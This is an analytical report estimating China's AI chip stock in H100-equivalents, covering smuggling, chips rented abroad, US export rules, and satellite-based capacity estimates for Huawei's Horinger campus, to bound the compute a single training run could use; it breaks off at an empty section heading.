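# How much of China's AI chip stock could one training run use?

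## How a chip count becomes an amount of training

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of such models. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C differ in speed, so analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) to get a national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that in April 2026 China owned or could rent abroad chips equal to about 2.8 million H100e. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million. The largest Chinese training runs on public record used tens of thousands of chips.

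Some of that gap exists because a developer may not want a bigger run. The rest comes from limits on how many chips can work on one job. Under stated assumptions, those limits give an upper bound on the compute a single run could use, even if no developer ever uses that much.

A developer can split the training of one model across thousands of chips. But in synchronous training, the usual method, all the chips exchange updates at every step, and the slowest chip or link sets the pace for the rest. Extra chips therefore help only if they share a network fast enough for that exchange. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the limits on China's chips matter little because the work can be divided. In a podcast exchange quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said, "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" and asked why China could not make up for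 weaker chips with four or ten times as many.

Chips on such a network form a cluster. A site is one data-centre campus, however many clusters or owners it has. A training run is one continuous job that produces one model. Unless another stage is named, "training run" here means the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It excludes earlier experiments and the later stages that refine the model.

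### The H100-equivalent

Engineers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In its database *AI Chip Sales*, the research institute Epoch AI converts chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk used the same method for its Chinese total.

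An "8-bit" chip rate is the chip's speed when each number takes up 8 bits. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 loses precision but usually makes a chip about twice as fast. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an engineering reference, lists the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8. Epoch AI chose 8-bit rates because it understands that the major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). The choice seldom changes how two chips compare, since halving the bits speeds up nearly every chip by the same factor.

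A total in H100e also includes chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, some of which are not yet installed in a data centre. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired. When it modelled OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI assumed a delay of 1.5 to 6 months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use.

### Supply, demand and a yardstick

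The training that a group of chips can supply is:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes to useful model calculations. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data from its own memory or from other chips. Well-tuned jobs commonly reach 35 to 50%, while poorly tuned ones reach 10 to 20%. The formula does not account for whether the chips share a network, whether they have enough memory to hold the model, or how many days the operator loses to broken parts.

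On the other side stands the training that a given model needs:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. The parameters a token passes through are called active. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. This rule omits the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text, and the calculations that developers deliberately repeat to save memory. It also covers only one run, so it excludes failed attempts, small experiments and later refinement.

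One H100e running at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) supplies 0.99e15 × 0.30 × 7.776e6, or about 2.3e21 FLOP (2.3 × 10²¹). This figure is the common yardstick from here on. On the same terms, 10,000 H100e supply 2.3e25 FLOP and 100,000 supply 2.3e26.

A hypothetical model shows how to use the two formulas together. With 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, it needs 6 × 4e10 × 3e13 = 7.2e24 FLOP, or roughly 3,100 H100e for 90 days. A stock of 2.8 million H100e would supply 6.5e27 FLOP in the same time, about 900 times as much. To use all of it, the developer would need about 30 times the active parameters (1.2 trillion) and 30 times the data (900 trillion tokens). So even if a single developer owned all of a country's chips and the networks were perfect, it might not have a use for the whole stock in one run.

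The yardstick moves a good deal with its assumptions.

| Assumption changed | FLOP per H100e |
|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 30% utilisation, 90 days) | 2.3e21 |
| 180 days | 4.6e21 |
| 40% utilisation | 3.1e21 |
| 8-bit training | 4.6e21 |
| All three together | 1.2e22 |

A longer run is the simplest of these changes, though it ties up the chips for twice as long. The doubling from 8-bit training is closer to an upper limit, because faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the network. The chips then spend a larger share of their time waiting for data, and utilisation tends to fall.

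Training in 8 bits normally uses 8-bit decimal numbers (FP8), but the H100e conversion also accepts rates for 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists no FP8 rate for Nvidia's older A100, of which ChinaTalk thinks China bought nearly 200,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the rating of Huawei's Ascend 910B is also based on its INT8 speed. The 16-bit figure is safer for chips like these, which is the main reason to base the yardstick on it.

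### Where the unit misleads

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took 1,495,352 of them. In the common unit, these come to only 223,658 H100e, about 0.15 each. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users because it has very high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory.

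The reason is that the two kinds of work use memory differently. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can fetch a parameter once and use it many times, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When a model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters again for each token. A model with 40 billion parameters, all active and stored in 8 bits each, takes up 40 gigabytes. An H100 fetches about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 84 tokens per second for one user, which takes about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Operators raise that share by serving many users at once, because the chip can use each fetched parameter for all of them, but it must also read separate data for each conversation.

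Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that takes in memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies it to the world's stock of AI chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The difference can be larger still for single chips. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on this index, whereas Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as about 2.5 H100e and the H200 as one. The index has weaknesses too, as the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput when Epoch AI checked the index on one large model, Kimi K3.

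The H100e is therefore the better of the available units for measuring training, but any errors in chip specification sheets carry over into it. You et al. found 16-bit ratings for the Ascend 910B that range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Published ratings for the 910C are closer together, at 780 to 800 trillion, but it had no published 8-bit rate, so they assumed roughly double the 16-bit rate, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. By these specifications, a 910C is worth 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, concluded that it performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

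A percentage like this will vary with the workload. If it holds for training, 100,000 of these chips do the work of 60,000 H100s rather than the roughly 77,000 that their nominal rating implies. An analyst can account for that loss by lowering either the rating or the utilisation, but lowering both would count it twice.

### Five discounts that overlap

Between a national total and a single run stand five discounts. The stock is dispersed over many sites, and distant sites can share a run only if the links between them are good enough. Cluster size sets another limit, because every added chip brings more traffic and more faults, even on one campus. Then there is chip mix: makes of chip differ in speed, number formats and software, which makes it hard to combine them in one job. Service commitments tie up the chips that answer users, unless their operator is willing to degrade or suspend the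 service. And ownership divides the stock among rival firms, none of which can simply call on the others' machines. (What counts here is control more than legal title. OpenAI, for one, rents its compute from other companies, as Epoch AI notes.)

Assigning a fraction to each discount and multiplying them all can give the wrong result. A hypothetical fleet of 100 equally fast chips, where each site is one cluster, illustrates the problem.

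| Site | Chips | Type | Owner | Serving users | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | all A | Firm 1 | 10 | 30 |
| South | 30 | all B | Firm 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten small sites | 30 | 10 A, 20 B | other firms | 20 | 10 |

Multiplying fleet-wide shares understates how many chips one run can use. Across the fleet, the largest site holds 40% of the chips, type A makes up 50%, half of all chips are free, and the largest owner has 40%. The product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or four chips, but Firm 1 can run a job on 30. North's chips are all of one type and all belong to Firm 1, so restricting the run to North already accounts for the limits on chip mix and ownership. Only service commitments reduce the count further, and they take up a quarter of the chips at North, compared with half across the fleet.

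Multiplication can also overestimate the largest possible run. If the sites are the same but North devotes 35 chips to users, South 15 and the small sites none, half the fleet is still free. Multiplying the fleet by the largest site's share and by the free share gives 20 chips. But North has only 5 chips free and South has 15, so the largest possible run uses 15.

Multiplying the fractions is reliable only when each one is a share of the chips left after the previous step. For example, the first could be the share of North's chips that are of one type, and the second the share of those that are free. In practice, it is easier to count the chips in each candidate cluster that meet every condition at once and take the largest count.

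The real stock overlaps in much the same way. In late November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that chips rented abroad made up roughly a fifth of China's compute, but about a third of its compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative. By these figures, rented compute was about twice as likely as the rest to be in a large cluster. For example, if 20 of every 100 units were rented and all 20 were in large clusters, only 40 of the other 80 would be. Applying a cluster-size discount calculated for the whole stock would therefore reduce the rented chips too much and the chips inside China too little.

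## ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk counted chips that were legally imported, smuggled in, made in China or rented abroad. A companion article instead estimated how many chips were needed to train and serve China's models, and reached nearly the same total.

| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
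| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk appears to have calculated the range for the total by adding the four low ends, which sum to 1.75 million, and the four high ends, which sum to 4.82 million. The total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. That should be rare if the errors are unrelated, in which case roughly combining the four ranges gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the ranges depend heavily on one analyst's judgement, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, so the wider range is safer to use.

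### Chips with a paper trail

The count of legal imports is the most certain part of the estimate. Nvidia and AMD, its smaller American rival, report their revenue publicly, and Nvidia designed several chips only for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk used, could therefore use the reported revenue from those chips to estimate how many were sold. Most of the uncertainty about legal imports comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide before the first US export controls of October 2022 and China's share of those sales is partly a guess.

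| Chip or maker | Units | H100e per unit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,798 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 498,971 |
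| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,560 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 0.19 | 36,729 |

The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules. H100e doesn't account for link speed, so they count the same as the A100 and H100. The table covers about 4.4 million chips, equivalent to 1.37 million H100e, or 0.31 H100e per chip. H20s make up more than a third of the chips but a sixth of the H100e total.

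SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The total of 1.31 million is within 5% of ChinaTalk's 1.25 million for Huawei. The number of chips is thus less uncertain than their performance relative to an H100. If a 910C does 60% of an H100's work, as DeepSeek's researchers found, instead of the 77% in the table, the Huawei total falls by about 109,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also left out makers such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no specifications. Its figures for several small makers stop in mid-2025.

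ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei come from the same data as Epoch AI's estimate, which put Chinese companies' holdings at roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. ChinaTalk's figures also add up to 1.16 million, so the match shows only that ChinaTalk copied the numbers correctly.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure combines two estimates. The 2024 estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and has a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. Such estimates are based on scattered cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* lists a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million.

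ChinaTalk made its 2025 estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, repeated this 200,000 times, and used the spread of the resulting totals as the estimate. The median was 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had put it at 240,000 before US prosecutors charged Supermicro employees with diverting some $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. That case led to a 30% increase, and another could lead to a similar one.

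Later in April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch AI listed every public allegation that chips had left legitimate channels, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nine tenths of that total. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres seem to hold some 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected (90% range 10 to 80%). The result was about 530,000 H100e.

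On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. Reporters had found around 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, selling anywhere from dozens of chips a month to 2,000 in a single order. The average of the two simulations has a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's median in H100e is 46% above ChinaTalk's, although its count of chips is only 23% higher (466,000 against 378,000). The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about chip models. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100e. Court documents and press reports on the Chinese grey market both support a large Blackwell share. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, but about a third of them were A100s in CNAS's estimation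 model, and Epoch AI puts the CNAS estimate at only 103,000 H100e.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Adding this figure to the known cases would probably count some chips twice, but the gap does suggest that smuggling on this scale took place.

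Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100e as about a third of China's total compute, not counting chips rented abroad. Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's own would raise ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e.

### Chips rented abroad

Rental is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the least certain. Cloud companies don't publish their customer lists, and none of the four big American ones would tell ChinaTalk what share of its compute serves Chinese firms. So ChinaTalk ran another simulation, with a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, most of them in Southeast Asia. The largest source of uncertainty was the cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for data centres in America,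 Europe and the rest of Asia, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated an upper and a lower limit instead. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the compute that the leading American labs use. That left about 9 million H100e that Chinese firms could in principle rent. Her lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median is about one and a half times her lower limit, perhaps largely because ChinaTalk allows for undiscovered rentals.

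Taking the rented chips out of ChinaTalk's total leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Under the usual assumptions, those chips could supply 4.2e27 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 6.5e27 for the full 2.8 million. More than a third of the total is therefore unavailable to any run that must take place in China.

### The official totals

China's government publishes a national figure in EFLOPS, or billion billion operations per second. Its value in H100e depends on whether those operations are 16-bit or 8-bit.

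| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 | – |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1,608,000 | 803,000 |
| April 2026 | 1,882 | 1,903,000 | 951,000 |

Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the June 2025 figure explicitly as 16-bit. The figure for the end of that year comes from a government speech that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, with no precision attached. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* attributes the 1,882 EFLOPS to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and describes the format only as one designed for AI. (The 6,000 in the headline comes from a comparison with the Top500 list of supercomputers, which uses a far more demanding kind of arithmetic and to which China no longer submits its best machines.)

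If the whole series is 16-bit, the official 1.6 million for the end of 2025 is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the official total doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by about 800,000 H100e, while Huawei produced only about 550,000 in the whole year. The research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for December, well below the official 1,590. Officials may have begun to count more data centres, or they may have switched to 8-bit rates. If they switched, the December figure is equal to 795 EFLOPS at 16 bits and China added almost nothing in six months, which is hard to believe. The official totals make ChinaTalk's order of magnitude more credible, but they are too uncertain to show whether the true number is 1 million or 2 million.

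Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is a better check. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 is 2 million. But the estimate dates from October 2026, when the world's stock was much larger, so 10% of that stock would be more than 2 million.

### What latency rules out

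ChinaTalk warned that Chinese developers probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance. If that were right, 1.8 million H100e would be the ceiling for training as well as for chips on Chinese soil. But a reader commented that the delay between China and a foreign data centre is no barrier to training, and the reader seems to be right.

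Synchronous training is sensitive to delays between chips in the same run, but the distance from the engineers to the data centre hardly matters. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a command from Beijing to Johor, some 4,500 kilometres away, takes at least 22 milliseconds, which is negligible for a job that runs for three months.

Moving the data isn't a serious obstacle either. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each, takes up 120 terabytes. A dedicated line of 10 gigabits per second would carry it in about 27 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which the same line could send back in under half an hour.

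ChinaTalk's claim does hold if a developer instead joins chips in Johor with chips in China, or with other rented chips in Europe, in one synchronous run. The updates would then have to cross the long link at every step instead of once at the end. For a trillion-parameter model, the 2 terabytes of updates at each step would take 27 minutes to cross the 10-gigabit line, so bandwidth would be as much of a problem as latency. The rented million is spread across many separate sites, so the relevant number for a single run is the size of the largest one.

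Law is a more serious constraint than distance. The same reader pointed to restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad. These restrictions would matter mostly for later training stages that use users' conversations, and less for pre-training on public text.

American law matters more, and it changed on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring chip sellers to get a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the limit as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's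 remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if each has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100.

By the usual measure, 750 H100s supply 1.7e24 FLOP in 90 days, under a quarter of what the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters needed. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a developer can't avoid it by linking several small ones. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, are exempt.

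The rule does not itself cut Chinese firms off from the chips they already rent, but operators who serve them must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date or risk losing access to future American chips. A 90-day training run that began on 1 December would end on 1 March, probably after that deadline, so a developer planning a long run abroad now has to consider whether the operator will let it finish.

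### Broken, idle and unserviceable chips

ChinaTalk counted all chips sold, whether or not they were in use, and did not subtract any that had permanently failed. This report has no figures from Chinese operators on permanent failures, but most of the stock is recent, which limits how much failures could change the count. Chip Briefing gives Epoch AI's count for the start of 2024 as 244,000 H100e, so about four fifths of the 1.16 million at the end of 2025 was less than two years old. The oldest models in ChinaTalk's table, the A100, the A800 and AMD's MI250X, total 101,000 H100e. If all of these had failed, the stock inside China would shrink by less than 6%.

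Installation delays reduce the number of chips in use by more, but only temporarily. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the wait is longer when chips go first to a company that assembles servers. With a three-month lag, about a quarter of Huawei's 2025 output, or 140,000 H100e, would not yet have been running at the end of that year. Most of it was probably running by the time ChinaTalk published in April.

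The main uncertainty is whether the smuggled chips could be used in one training run. Nvidia won't service clusters built from them, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. They also tend to reach China in small lots. One dealer, described in press reports cited by Epoch AI, filled orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and an order for 2,400 was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. A buyer could gather thousands of matching chips in one place from such sources, but it would be slow and conspicuous. However, the two biggest alleged schemes moved tens of thousands of chips each, so some end users may well have received them in bulk.

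A pessimistic count that excludes all smuggled chips and all the oldest ones gives 1.27 million H100e inside China. Using Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling and excluding no chips gives 2.03 million. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million is in the upper half of that range.

### From spring to December 2026

The mix of chips in China's new supply in 2026 surprised forecasters. One forecast for the year was that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or some 800,000 H100e at 2.5 each, with a 90% range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. In that forecast, legally imported H200s made up about 60% of the total and Huawei chips about 25%.

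The H200, which counts as one H100e, could well have become the main source. The United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese firms buy it. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May 2026 ten companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but none had received any. By then Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, was holding up the deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 each in August, while regulators told buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong.

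Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. Those chips equal a third of the stock ChinaTalk counts inside China, but almost none of them can run in Hong Kong. They would draw 750 megawatts at the 10 kilowatts that Tom's Hardware gives for a server with eight H200s, and Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total.

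Financial Express reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 per chip, the price in two H100 smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list, that would be 96,000 chips, though some of them may be among those in Hong Kong. The shipments therefore added between 20,000 and 100,000 H100e to the mainland stock, at most about a fifth of the 480,000 that the forecast implied.

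Huawei made up the difference, at least on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI based this estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most AI chips need and that Huawei struggles to obtain.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
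|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 240,000 Chinese, 80,000 smuggled |

Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports a lower figure from a leaked transcript, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts Huawei's total capacity for 2026 at roughly 750,000 chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Huawei's reported target for the 950PR alone is the same number, so Liang may have meant only that model. If he meant all of Huawei's chips, and each counts as about half an H100, as the 950 does, Huawei adds only about 380,000 H100e in the year.

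Not all of the output will be usable by December, because Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Without the 950DT, Epoch AI's estimate falls to about 720,000 H100e. Adding those chips and about 50,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's count gives roughly 2.6 million H100e inside China in December 2026. Using Liang's figure and the lowest H200 count gives 2.2 million. Neither total includes chips smuggled during 2026 or the year's output from Huawei's Chinese rivals, for which there is no comparable estimate.

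Rentals abroad may not have grown as fast as the stock inside China. They make up roughly a fifth of China's compute in ChinaTalk's illustrative figures from late November, compared with 36% in its spring count. If the stock inside China is 2.6 million H100e and rentals are a fifth of the total, then China rents about 650,000 H100e abroad, which is close to King's lower limit, and the total is about 3.3 million. If rentals are still the 1 million H100e in ChinaTalk's spring count, the total is 3.6 million.

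The new chips inside China are also less suited to training than their H100e rating suggests. Half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes a user's prompt. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the older 910C.

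## Huawei's Horinger campus and the largest single sites

The chips inside China sit on many campuses, often hundreds of kilometres apart. Unless a developer connects distant sites by network, a training run has to fit on one campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power (electrical capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling). A 90-day run using the whole campus would get 1.9e26 FLOP under the usual assumptions.

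### From cooling equipment to chips

The 81,000 is not an official figure. Epoch AI worked it out largely from satellite images, with a method that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can count the cooling units in a sharp satellite image, along with the number and size of their fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates those visible features to the heat a unit can remove. That gives the power of the computers:

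IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow that corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

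Cooling equipment indicates how much a building could run, but some of the racks (server cabinets) may be empty. Reported occupancy in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, is about 76%, and Epoch AI applies that rate to Huawei's buildings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, gives the four buildings with dense cooling a capacity of 286 megawatts. At 76% occupancy, that becomes 217 megawatts, close to the 216 that Epoch AI projects for the same buildings. Three of the four were running in August, and with every rack full they would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

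The last step is to convert power into chips. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to infer the chip models, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Xataka reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network equipment. At 0.76 H100e for each 910C and 0.34 for each 910B, the chips come to about 82,500 H100e, within 2% of Epoch AI's figure.

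Each of these steps can introduce errors. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that uncertainty alone gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

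A mistake on that scale is unlikely at Horinger. Xataka reports that Epoch AI checked its 286-megawatt estimate against the campus substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts), and the estimate lies between the two. The check is loose because a substation also has to power the cooling, and operators don't always buy enough generators for the full load.

The occupancy rate is harder to check because it describes the whole zone, and Huawei may fill its own halls faster or more slowly than its neighbours. If a 910C does only 60% of an H100's work, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the campus is equivalent to about 66,000 H100s, even if Epoch AI's chip count is exactly right.

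### One campus, several halls

Builders began clearing land in three zones at Horinger in October 2023. The North Zone lacks the cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI counts only the West and South zones, whose buildings open one at a time.

| Building | Zone | Running by | H100e added | MW added | Campus total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 22,000 | 45 | 41,000 |
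| 5 | South | August 2026 | 40,000 | 83 | 81,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 23,000 | 46 | 104,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (estimate) | 37,000 | 135 | 141,000 |

The first three dates are those of the earliest satellite images in which Epoch AI judged a building to be running, so the buildings could have started some weeks earlier. One clue is a coloured smear over the cooling fans, which appears when they are spinning because satellites record colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it.

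The older 910Bs are probably in Building 1. It opened first, and it has the least compute per megawatt of the four buildings that use the 910 generation.

These dates matter because a training run needs its chips for months. A 90-day run started at Horinger in early June 2026 would have had about 41,000 H100e, half of what the campus held by the time the run ended. The local government announced a completion filing for Building 2 around 23 September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers, which gives a date of 22 December. A 90-day run on all 104,000 H100e could therefore finish in March 2027 at the earliest.

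Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and again applies the 76% occupancy rate, which gives 76,000 chips, each equivalent to about half an H100. The building would increase the campus's IT power by 62% but its compute by only 36%. Construction of Building 3 had not begun by August. According to one report, a second phase would expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings, but this is unconfirmed.

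Even the 81,000 H100e may not be usable in a single training run. Epoch AI's directory of data centres groups nearby buildings (usually less than 10 kilometres apart) that share an owner or operator, and Epoch warns that they "may or may not be networked together". If Huawei has not connected the buildings with a fast enough network, the largest run at Horinger would have to fit in Building 5, whose 40,000 H100e would supply 9.2e25 FLOP in 90 days, about half as much as the whole campus.

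### The largest site in operation

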